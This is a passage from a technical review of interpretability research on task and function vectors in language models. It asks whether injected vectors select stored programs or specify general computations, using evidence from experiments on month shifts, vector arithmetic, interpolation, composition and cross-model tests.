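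| Months in the demonstrations | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Correct minus neighbouring answers, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

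Three of the 12 shifts could account for nearly all of the rise from 8% to 26%. Without a vector, the model repeats the query, which is correct only for a shift of zero, or one shift in 12. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 worked perfectly and the other nine never did, average accuracy would be 3 in 12, or 25%. Those three are the shifts for which a task other than the intended one also gives the correct answer.

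With demonstrations from September to December, 95% of the injected answers were neighbouring months, split about evenly between the month before and the month after. When the query was one of those four months, every answer was a neighbour, so the failures were not due to unfamiliar queries. The researchers also tried 672 combinations of layer and strength for the faulty vectors, and correct answers did not outnumber neighbouring ones in any of them.

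This result fits the stored-program reading well. "Next month" and "previous month" are far more common in ordinary text than "seven months later", and a prompt that repeats three months gives less evidence about the rule than one that uses nine. The vector seems to select the most familiar task close to the one in the prompt.

The model's own answers fit this reading less well. Given demonstrations from January to June, it got even the hardest shift right 83% of the time on test months that it could not simply copy from the examples. It must have either represented k somewhere or worked out the answer without a single representation of k. The extracted vector did not retain whatever the model used, so a vector that falls back to a familiar task doesn't show that the model does too.

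The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, and the comparison depends on one method of extracting the vectors. Vectors made by Hendel and colleagues' method produced neighbouring months more often than correct ones, even when the demonstrations used the whole year. With Todd and colleagues' method, the best score was +0.35, so even at their best the vectors carried the intended shift imperfectly.

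### Results that would favour each side

A decisive experiment would use a rule that the model can apply after seeing demonstrations but almost never without them, even when the prompt names the task. If the general-computation reading is right, a vector taken from those demonstrations would make the model apply the rule to new queries without demonstrations in the prompt. Researchers would have to count familiar answers separately from correct ones, as in the month experiment, because average accuracy can hide a switch to another task.

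The stored-program reading predicts that the vector would make the model perform the nearest familiar task rather than the new rule. One failed extraction would not establish this, since different extraction methods use different heads. The evidence would be much stronger if vectors from several methods led to the same familiar answer while the model followed the new rule with the demonstrations in place.

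Small models would allow an even cleaner test, because researchers control everything in their training. They could train a transformer to add every number from 1 to 30 except 17, then extract a vector from prompts whose examples add 17. If the vector makes the model add 17 to new numbers, the vector has specified a task that was missing from training. If the model adds 16 or 18, the vector has selected the closest task from training. Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend on how many other tasks the model was trained on.

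## Whether vectors can be combined and interpolated

Chollet's version of the stored-program reading predicts that a point between two vectors gives an intermediate program. If the general-computation reading is right, researchers should be able to assemble a vector for a new task from parts of the vectors they extracted for known tasks.

### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues tried to assemble a task in this way. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), copy the last item (France) or name the capital of the first country (Rome). They extracted a function vector for each of these tasks and combined the three to make a vector for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country (Paris):

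v(last-capital) = v(last-copy) + v(first-capital) − v(first-copy)

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part for the position, a part for the operation and a part common to all these tasks:

(last + copy + common) + (first + capital + common) − (first + copy + common) = last + capital + common

The "first" and "copy" components cancel out. But if a vector also contains a component specific to one pairing of position and operation, the sum will contain components for the wrong pairings and may fail.

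The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks that apply an operation to the last item of a list. Unlike most of the earlier scores, these scores include queries that the model answers incorrectly even when given demonstrations.

| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted from the task itself | Vector made by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
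| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Product → company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English → French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For capitals, the sum did nearly twice as well as ten demonstrations and four times as well as the vector extracted from last-capital prompts, possibly because GPT-J often fails at last-capital, so the prompts give a poor vector, while the sum draws on simpler tasks. The sum scored low on antonyms, but the model could barely do that task with demonstrations either. Past tenses and plurals were clearer failures, because the model got about 90% right with demonstrations and under 30% with the sum. But the extracted vectors did just as badly there, so the problem may be function vectors for these list tasks rather than adding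 them. Addition made things worse only on the French task.

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from the context and transforming it may depend on separate mechanisms, which would explain why their vectors can be added. All eight tests make the same change, from the first item to the last, so they provide little evidence about combining two transformations. *As X, Do Y* (2026) reports a similar limit for prompts that assign both a persona and a task, where the two combine approximately by addition in only part of the model's processing.

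*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) added a vector trained on antonyms to one trained on English-to-French translation, so that a model would give the French word for an English word's opposite. The sum was competitive with, but not as good as, a vector trained on ten examples of the combined task.

Antonyms and translation are a convenient pair because the order hardly matters, but in arithmetic it often does. Adding 10 to 3 and then doubling gives 26, while doubling first and then adding 10 gives 16. The sum of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't specify which step comes first. Adding vectors can therefore produce only combinations whose order doesn't matter or is determined elsewhere in the network.

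Todd's sums go beyond interpolation in one respect. Any blend of three vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, lies inside the triangle they form. The minus sign puts the last-capital vector outside that triangle, at the fourth corner of a parallelogram. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such sums as triggering the right procedures for novel tasks. But the model may already have had a vector at that corner, just as word2vec already had one for "queen". GPT-J can do last-capital to some extent from demonstrations, so the sum could be another way to reach a program it already had.

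### Several tasks in one prompt

A prompt can also mix demonstrations of different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models sums with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 demonstrations of each in random order, followed by a query such as "91 + 83 →". In one example, Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers 52, 22, 13 and 11% of the probability. The researchers call this task superposition, and they also found it in GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B. The models often favoured one task even though the demonstrations were evenly divided. After the first token of the answer, a model tends to continue with a single task.

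A model can divide its probability between the answers to two tasks even if it was never trained on prompts that mix tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network of 86 million weights to add a number from 0 to 9, with only one such task in each training prompt. When they mixed demonstrations of "add 2" and "add 6" in one prompt, the network split its probability between the two answers roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations of each.

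The Bayesian version of the stored-program reading predicts this split in probability, whereas a blend of the two programs might have added 4. But splitting the probability was the right response anyway, because no demonstration in the prompt added 4. To find out how points between two vectors affect the model, researchers have to inject those points.

They did this in Llama 3 8B, using Hendel's kind of task vector. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at positions that matched the proportions of the demonstrations, at least in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks. The researchers then injected artificial mixtures:

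v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

The mixture made the model give some probability to both answers when the tasks were copying the first or the second of two numbers, and also when they were translating a number into German or Italian. But injected mixtures put more probability on irrelevant outputs than mixed demonstrations did, and the split between the two answers followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixing vectors is enough to produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it. Within a single task, demonstrations build a vector almost additively, which Wang and colleagues suggest may also help explain superposition.

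These mixtures fit the Bayesian account better than Chollet's continuous space of programs. However, a smooth blend was unlikely to appear, because there is no language halfway between German and Italian that a model would be expected to produce.

### Points between two tasks

A later test used mixtures for which theory gives an exact prediction. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, Markov chains and linear regression problems. With three training tasks of each kind, the model's internal state was approximately

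h ≈ average state + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + current token

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors, and the weights β are positive and sum to one. Each weight closely tracked the Bayesian probability of its task given the sequence so far.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Suppose one die shows a six 50% of the time and another 10%. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the model should give a six a probability of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. This brought the models' outputs much closer to such targets. For Markov chains, the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the researchers assigned the weights to the wrong tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20.

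This is good causal evidence that a model can mix task vectors in a controlled way. But it doesn't show whether the model averages the tasks' answers or performs a single intermediate task, because both give the same output in all three settings. Averaging the probabilities for two dice gives the probabilities for another possible die, such as one that shows a six 22% of the time. Averaging two Markov chains' transition tables gives another transition table, and averaging the predictions of two linear functions gives the predictions of a linear function with averaged coefficients.

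Addition separates the two possibilities better, because an equal mix of the answers "7" and "11" does not produce "9". In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to add a fixed number k to each input, with every number as a separate token. They averaged the model's states over many prompts for each k to get task vectors. These lay almost exactly on a straight line in order of k, with one direction accounting for more than 99.9% of the variation between them. When the researchers injected points between the vectors for the smallest and largest k, the model usually added the corresponding intermediate number, and the target answer was almost always among its top three.

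Combining the two vectors therefore produced a setting between theirs on the same scale, as Chollet's version predicts. A shared procedure with an adjustable k would explain this equally well, as it would for Hu and colleagues' addition vectors. It's also unclear how new the intermediate tasks were. The model was trained on k values of 1, 4, 7 and so on, which already include 4, the midpoint between 1 and 7.

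Hong and colleagues similarly found that, for points moving around a circle, mixing two task vectors gave a circle of intermediate radius. This is weaker evidence than the addition result, because averaging two predicted positions at the same angle would also give an intermediate radius.

Tang and colleagues give a more general account, in which in-context learning means finding a task's position in a concept subspace. In their linear model, every task is a list of coefficients, w, that depends on a much shorter list of numbers, β:

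w = Uβ

U is a fixed set of directions shared by all the tasks, and the demonstrations only have to determine β. Midpoints make sense by construction, because a β halfway between the values for two tasks puts each prediction halfway between the two tasks' predictions.

Researchers tested Llama 3 8B on 34 factual relations, such as a country and its capital, and looked for directions in the model's state that varied with the target outputs. A concept subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, captured 98% of this shared variation. Accuracy was 66.0% with 12 consistent demonstrations and 40.0% when the researchers disrupted the demonstrations. Patching in only the concept subspace from the consistent prompt raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap. Patching in all the other dimensions had no effect. When the researchers swapped in the subspace contents from a different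 relation, the model followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

Some of the recovered accuracy could come from copying the answer rather than the task. The patches were at layer 30 of 32, far later than the layers where function vectors work, and the state may already hold the answer by that point. In the main test, the patches also came from a run on the same query.

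The swaps also go from one known relation to another, so the concept-subspace account doesn't establish that points between known tasks in language models give sensible new tasks. Even defining the relation halfway between "capital of" and "official language of" is hard. The best evidence that interpolation can produce sensible new tasks comes from small models and tasks that vary along a single numerical scale.

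Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that models don't represent unfamiliar tasks as points between familiar ones. In a further experiment, three main tasks made up 90% of the training data and many rarer tasks made up the rest. With enough rare tasks, the model learned to handle unseen tasks, using directions nearly at right angles to those of the three main task vectors. Removing the main-task directions eliminated at least 84% of what the model gained from context on the main tasks, but at most 13% on unseen ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 85 to 100% of the gain on unseen tasks and at most 4% on the main ones.

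The researchers found a similar pattern in 11 of 12 pretrained language models, where prompts with unnatural versions of Todd's tasks gave states nearly orthogonal to the subspace of the ordinary tasks. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the small transformers, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal to any small subspace, and the researchers did not intervene in the pretrained models.

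### Negation in unseen sentences

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerned a different kind of combination, in which a rule applies to any suitable arrangement of words. Hitomi Yanaka and Taisei Yamamoto, in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (June 2026), tested whether a vector could carry such a rule for negation. One task was to find the negating word in sentences such as "I do not call customer service often", and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that "not" negates. The test sentences combined words in ways that the demonstrations did not.

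The researchers extracted vectors by both Todd's and Hendel's methods and injected them into zero-shot prompts. They counted only sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The vectors reached about 90% accuracy on GPT-J and 80% on Qwen3 4B when the task was to find the negating word. Accuracy was between 0 and 50% when the task was to find the scope, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

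Success on negating words doesn't require much understanding of negation, because every sentence contained "not", "no" or "n't" and the model only had to pick out one of these three strings. Even with demonstrations, GPT-J scored 62.0% and Qwen3 64.3%, no better than the 64.7% of a simple baseline. The scope task is a better test of whether the vector carries a rule about sentence structure, and the vectors mostly failed it.

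Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that scope answers often contain several words, which may be harder to produce from one vector. That can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors had only a slight effect on GPT-J even when the task was to give just the last word of the scope ("often" in the example). GPT-J scored only 24.5% on this version when given demonstrations, so it may never have formed a good representation of the rule. The result is evidence against a general vector for negation in these two fairly small models, but not against the broader idea that vectors can represent rules.

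### Whether models compute the intermediate step

Language models often have to apply one function to the result of another, as when they go from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. With f for the first step and g for the second, the answer is

y = g(f(x))

A model could compute g(f(x)) by working out f(x) and then applying g, or it could have learned to go from x to the answer directly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found both, using the logit lens to look for f(x) in cases where Llama 3 3B answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the intermediate result was easy to see. For "bogus", one would expect "authentic" to appear in the middle layers before "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became visible, so the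 model went from "Cape Fear" to 1942 with no sign of "Martin Scorsese".

The logit lens can miss information, but Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results with another decoding method and with interventions. Most examples clearly showed one route or the other. The form of the task doesn't determine which route a model takes, since the route also varied between tasks with the same arithmetic structure, such as adding 10 or 100 and then doubling.

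A better predictor was how well the task fitted a word2vec-style offset, a single vector that leads from the representation of each input to that of its final answer. The better the fit, the weaker the signs of the intermediate step, and this relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. So when training has left a model with a shortcut from question to answer, the model seems to use it. This looks like retrieval, even though the task can be described as a composition.

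A model that can do two steps separately can't always combine them. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B got the combination wrong in 20 to 100% of the examples where it got each step right separately. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that can write out the intermediate step.

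Hong and colleagues have stronger evidence of step-by-step composition within a single forward pass. They gave Gemma-2 27B pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra" and "Nantes, Paris", which required it to go from a city to a country and then to the capital. They patched the output of one small group of heads from prompts that asked for a country's telephone code into these capital-city prompts. When the code prompt ended with "Oshawa", a Canadian city, and the capital prompt with "Florence", the patched model leaned towards "Ottawa". In a test that patched from prompts about universities and codes into prompts about cities and capitals, this kind of answer ranked first more than 40% of the time, although it had usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands before patching.

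The patched heads must have carried the country, because neither prompt asked for the capital of Canada. A later step turned the country into its capital. The heads had little effect with only two demonstrations, and the smaller Gemma-2 2B had a much weaker version of the mechanism.

Off-by-one addition also separates into steps. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* took the output of the heads that add one to a sum and inserted it into a prompt without sums, such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with 3. The heads' combined output shifted the model's answer towards 4. The second step, adding one, can therefore be applied to copying as well as to sums. This is what one would expect if the model builds unusual tasks from reusable parts.

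### Separating composition from interpolation

None of these results fully separates the two readings. The strongest evidence for composition is that Gemma models can reuse an intermediate country or an added "+1" in a different task, but both experiments patched the outputs of particular heads rather than combining function vectors. The best evidence for interpolation is that addition vectors lie along a line, but this would also fit a shared procedure with an adjustable setting. In Todd's sums, the resulting vector lies outside the range of interpolation, but the model may already have been familiar with the task.

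A cleaner experiment would test combinations missing from training. Researchers could train a small transformer on lists of symbols, where each task pairs a position in the list with an invented substitution table. Training would include the last position with most of the tables, and table 7 with most of the positions, but never the last position with table 7. The researchers would then use the addition and subtraction method of Todd and colleagues to build a vector for the missing pair, and inject it into prompts with new lists.

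In Todd's example, the four tasks give Italy, Rome, France and Paris, so even a wrong answer would show which task the model performed. If the model usually gave the answer for the missing pair, it would have composed a task for which it had no stored program. If it instead gave an answer from one of the three tasks in the sum, or from another training pair, the sum would only be selecting among stored programs or mixing them. The researchers should also check whether the model can do the missing task from demonstrations, because if it can't, its failure with the summed vector would be weak evidence against composition.

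Researchers could use the same model to test interpolation if some of its tasks added a number to a symbol's position in the alphabet. They would leave "add 4" out of training, then inject the midpoint between the vectors for "add 2" and "add 6". If the model consistently added 4, that would support a continuous space, while splitting the probability between adding 2 and adding 6 would support Bayesian averaging. The model might pass this test but fail the one with the missing pair, which would mean that its vectors allow interpolation along a scale but not the assembly of new tasks from parts.

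## How much of a task a single vector carries

Neither reading can explain more of in-context learning than the vector itself accounts for. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, models with an injected task vector kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, so the vector accounted for most of it. Those experiments covered seven models and short tasks with one-token answers. In later studies, which covered tasks that run in both directions, counting, longer answers and dozens of other models, a single vector often accounted for much less.

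### One blended demonstration

Yuxin Dong and colleagues conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, blended from all the demonstrations in the original prompt. If so, a model given the vector can do only what it could do with one demonstration.

Their argument starts from a simplified transformer that has to learn rules of the form y = Wx from examples. Here x and y are vectors and W is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. The best one-layer model of this kind estimates W as a sum with one term for each demonstration:

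W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

The first term maps a query x to y₁(x₁ · x), the first demonstration's answer scaled by how well its input matches the query. A single term can therefore produce only multiples of one vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Ten demonstrations give ten terms, whose outputs can point in up to ten independent directions.

Dong and colleagues prove that when an arrow separates each input from its output, training has solutions in which the arrow positions collect weighted sums of the demonstrations. With weights βᵢ, the vector at the last arrow holds a blended input and a blended output:

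x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ

Injecting this vector into a zero-shot prompt gives the model one demonstration, x̄ → ȳ. The model's estimate is then W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one no matter how many demonstrations were combined to form the vector.

A rank-one matrix can't swap two things, except in special cases. Any such matrix has the form W = abᵀ. Suppose that it turns x into y and also turns y back into x:

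y = a(b · x) and x = a(b · y)

Both x and y are then multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to y gives x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x. So c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. A matrix that swaps (1, 0) with (0, 1), for instance, must have rank two.

Real language models show some signs of the same blending. Dong and colleagues found that the final arrow attends broadly to the demonstrations' answers just before the layer where injection works best. Wang and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of single-example vectors closely approximates the function vector of a full prompt.

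### Tasks that run in both directions

To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their inverses. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch each letter's case, so the answer is "d". The table shows some of the results for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: vector | Both directions: demonstrations | Both directions: vector |
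|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ↔ upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English ↔ French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| English ↔ Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Verb ↔ "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Present ↔ past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |

On the first six tasks, the vector kept about nine tenths or more of the model's accuracy when the task ran in one direction, but only half to two thirds when it ran in both. In case swapping, the model with the vector could produce the right letter, but its case was almost random. Averaging the two directions would have this effect, because combining "a → A" with "B → b" loses the information about which case goes with which.

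The model also did poorly on several of these tasks when given demonstrations. Llama 7B put verbs in the past tense 98% of the time and reversed the change 99% of the time, but was right only 52% of the time when the prompt mixed the two. A model that handled just one direction would score about 50%. The vector's low score is therefore weak evidence about vectors, since the model may not have worked out the task from the demonstrations. Case swapping is the best evidence because the model did it perfectly with demonstrations.

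The proof also rules out one-way translation, yet the vector reached 84% on English to French. In the simplified model, a rank-one matrix can produce only multiples of one answer, and "bonjour" and "chien" are not multiples of each other. A pretrained model, however, already has the French words in its weights, so the prompt only has to indicate that it should translate. The rank-one limit therefore can't apply literally to language models, though the looser idea that blending destroys some information still fits the results.

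Antonyms are also a swap, and the vector produced them fairly accurately. Dong and colleagues treat them as the special case y = −x. Adding the same offset can't turn both "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", but multiplying by −1 can, since −(−x) = x. This would work if the model represented "happy" and "sad" as opposite points on one scale. But a rank-one matrix can reverse only one scale, so "tall" and "short" would have to lie along the same line as "happy" and "sad", and good accuracy doesn't show that they do.

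A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same task whether the query is "hot" or "cold", so blending demonstrations from both directions loses nothing important. In case swapping, the model has to check the query's case to determine which way to convert it.

The task vector's failure on case swapping counts against the general-computation reading. The rule is simple and the model can apply it, so a vector that refers to functions should be able to refer to this one. The stored-program reading predicts the failure more easily, because ordinary text contains many opposites but few instructions to switch the case of every letter. But the result also complicates that reading, since the model can carry out the task perfectly from a prompt whose task vector doesn't specify it. If the prompt selects a program for case swapping, something other than this vector must do part of the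 selecting.

Dong and colleagues then tried several vectors at once. In prompts with one to four demonstrations, they put a separate task vector at every arrow instead of only at the last one. On the two-way tasks, Llama 13B scored 67.2% with four demonstrations and no vector, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with five. The extra vectors added about one to two points at every prompt length. This is a weak test of whether several vectors can encode both directions of a task, since the demonstrations already showed both.

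In the same experiment, the vector helped more than an ordinary demonstration. On linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, Llama 13B scored 56% with one demonstration in the prompt and 85% with a vector and no demonstrations. The vector has the form of a single example but contains evidence from ten.

### A vector that forms just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined where in a prompt the task vector forms and how long its effect lasts. They applied Hendel's method to three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights, using question-and-answer prompts and taking the vector from the colon right before the answer. When they instead patched the state from another formatting token, such as the "Q" or the line break, into the same token of a zero-shot prompt, accuracy stayed near zero on most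 tasks.

Yet a simple classifier could tell from the state at any of these tokens, almost without error, which of 14 tasks the demonstrations showed. The model therefore represents the task throughout the prompt, but mostly in a form that has no effect when researchers patch it elsewhere. The colon after "Q" was a partial exception, because patching its state into the final colon restored some tasks.

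This pattern fits the programming analogy, because a program can fetch a function reference just before calling the function, but it fits a lookup equally well. Under either reading, the vector is not the model's lasting record of the task, and neither reading explains how the model produces the vector from that record.

On most tasks, more demonstrations improved the vector about as much as they improved the model. The exceptions were two tasks in which the model had to count the fruit in a list such as "lime, newt, bunny", or the colours in a similar list. All three models became much better at these tasks with more demonstrations, but even vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy.

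Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which may not fit into one local vector. Overwriting the state at the colon could also delete a count that earlier layers had begun. Timing may also matter, because an injected vector arrives only after the model has processed the list without information about which items to count. With demonstrations in the prompt, the model can identify fruit as it processes the list, much as Sen Sharma and colleagues found when a question came before a list.

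The counting tasks also transferred badly in three Qwen3 models. But translating into French and picking the first of five words transferred badly too, although both are easy, so task complexity can't be the only reason for failure.

Counting the fruit in a list of three is a familiar task, so the failure is evidence against the stored-program prediction that one vector is enough for any familiar task. The general-computation reading can explain the result more easily because it predicts failures on complex rules, but only if the shared machinery can't count to three when a vector triggers it.

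On tasks with longer answers, the vector sometimes worked for the whole answer if the task was to repeat one operation, such as giving three antonyms, or to rearrange a list. But it carried only the first operation if the task combined different ones. For the query "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch", the correct answer is "Banjul, light, Nintendo", but a vector from the colon would restore only the first step, naming the capital.

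The information for later steps appears at later tokens. Li and colleagues took states from the commas inside the demonstrated answers and patched them into the matching commas of an answer given without demonstrations. The next item was correct 20 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% with the vector from the colon. Items after that one were almost always wrong. Because these scores are lower than those for single tasks, Li and colleagues suggest, but have not shown directly, that the colon and the commas each hold part of the representation.

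A mixed task therefore looks like a series of separate calls, each made when needed. Programs often work this way, but something has to store the order of the calls, and the vector at the colon apparently doesn't. Chollet's account has a similar gap, because in his example one prompt retrieves one program that rewrites a whole poem, while here an answer of three items seems to need at least three keys.

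### Instructions, demonstrations and images

A prompt can also set a task without examples, as in "Map a country to its capital city". If a model has one representation of that task, instructions and demonstrations should both lead to it. Guy Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

They used a large Llama model to write instructions for about 50 tasks, then searched for influential heads much as Todd and colleagues did. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that was about equally probable but did not describe the task, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for something else. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

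Of the 20 strongest heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as one would expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the activations.

A vector built from the instruction heads' outputs on prompts with demonstrations generally worked better than one built from the demonstration heads' outputs on prompts with instructions. Learning from demonstrations may be the more basic ability. OLMo 2's developers released versions from several stages of its training. Demonstration vectors worked even in the base model, while instruction vectors improved after training on instructions and again after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs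 of better and worse answers.

A small overlap between the heads found for instructions and those found for demonstrations is weak evidence that the model represents the task separately in each case. Adler and colleagues found only two or three heads in common out of ten when they applied two search methods to the same task. Different heads can also write similar information into the residual stream. The searches for instructions and demonstrations used different comparison prompts, which affects what patching can detect. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

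Models that process both text and images seem to share more. Grace Luo, Trevor Darrell and Amir Bar patched activations between the two kinds of input and found that these models encode task information common to both, as Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) recount in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*. This is compatible with the result on instructions, because comparing heads shows which components supply the information, while patching shows whether the information still works after researchers move it.

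Shared information doesn't guarantee that a single vector is enough for visual tasks. Ding and colleagues tested Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images, and found that task vectors extracted from demonstrations left accuracy close to the zero-shot level. Methods that searched for suitable attention heads, or trained the values of the vectors, did better.

If task information carries over from words to pictures, it can't depend entirely on a prompt's wording, which favours the general-computation reading. The differences between instructions and demonstrations weaken that support, because a function that the model represents once should not need two vectors from mostly different heads. A supporter of the stored-program reading can allow several vectors to act as keys to one program, but the reading then predicts less about which prompts should produce the same vector.

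### Thirty-six models

The original experiments used a few models, mostly GPT-J and Llama and Pythia models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and four other languages. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with a vector and no demonstrations to accuracy with five demonstrations.

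The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-demonstration accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the standard settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in 53% of cases. With the best settings found in a search over up to 1,024 heads and strengths from half to 64 times the normal one, they still fell below half in 24% of cases. Task vectors fell below half in 31%. These figures are generous to the methods, because each was scored at its best layer in each case.

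Some of the failures came from the choice of heads. On the capitals task, the function vector for one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating from English into another language generally took more heads than translating into English. Todd and colleagues needed only ten heads for GPT-J, so the finding that a few heads carry the task doesn't hold for every model.

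Task vectors worked better in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion weights. Further training on instructions tended to improve function vectors and make task vectors worse. The researchers found no general pattern in the number of layers, the type of attention or other design features that explained the differences. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with Gemma 3, where task vectors worked but function vectors failed completely. They suspect that the way Gemma rescales its internal states makes the added vector too weak.

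These models could do the tasks from five demonstrations, but in many cases neither method captured how they did them. This weakens both readings about equally, because their supporters can no longer assume that a result from GPT-J holds for language models in general. It especially weakens the claim that a compact vector triggers machinery common to many tasks, because the same method can work for one task and fail for another within a single model.

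### Replacing demonstrations with two vectors

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues reported that two trained vectors could replace demonstrations where one could not. They add both to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. One of them, the readout vector r, goes to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector c goes to most of the other tokens, including the query:

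new embedding = old embedding + r/√N_r, for the N_r readout tokens

new embedding = old embedding + c/√N_c, for the N_c context tokens

Dividing by the square root keeps the total size of the change the same in long and short prompts. The researchers trained the vectors on correct answers, using prompts both with and without demonstrations, and left the model's weights unchanged.

The tests covered five models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights and the 18 tasks from Hendel's experiments. The two vectors averaged 91.5% accuracy, slightly above the 90.8% that the models reached with 15 demonstrations. Extracted task vectors averaged 75.8% and function vectors 48.2%. A single trained vector, added to all the same tokens, trailed the pair by 27.5 points on the third of cases that suited it best and by 43.7 points on the third that suited it least.

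This is because the two groups of tokens need different changes. Before training, Ding and colleagues calculated which change to each group would reduce the model's error fastest. The cosine similarity between the two directions was never above 0.20, so they were close to perpendicular, and one shared vector had to be a compromise. Sharing also wastes part of the change on tokens that don't matter. If two readout tokens matter and 18 context tokens don't, a vector shared by all 20 gives only √(2/20), or about 32%, of the initial improvement from a vector applied to the two readout tokens alone.

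A single vector can still be enough for a task. Yang and colleagues trained task vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, and one vector at a middle layer and the last token reached 83.5% accuracy, which was better than demonstrations. Training separate vectors for the last five tokens raised accuracy only to 86.4%, and using a vector at every fourth layer gave 82.4%. On their seven datasets, one well-placed vector worked nearly as well as several. In Ding's experiment, by contrast, the single vector had to perform two functions at different positions.

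Like results from any trained vector, these don't show what a model extracts from demonstrations. Neither study tested case swapping or counting, where extracted vectors failed. It would be interesting to try the context vector on counting because, unlike a vector at the final colon, it changes how the model processes the list itself, as demonstrations can.

A trained vector may also need to carry very little information about the task. For classifying film reviews, Yang and colleagues built a substitute vector designed only to make both "positive" and "negative" more likely, and at most layers it worked about as well as the trained one. The substitute supplied the possible answers, and the rest of the model classified the review.

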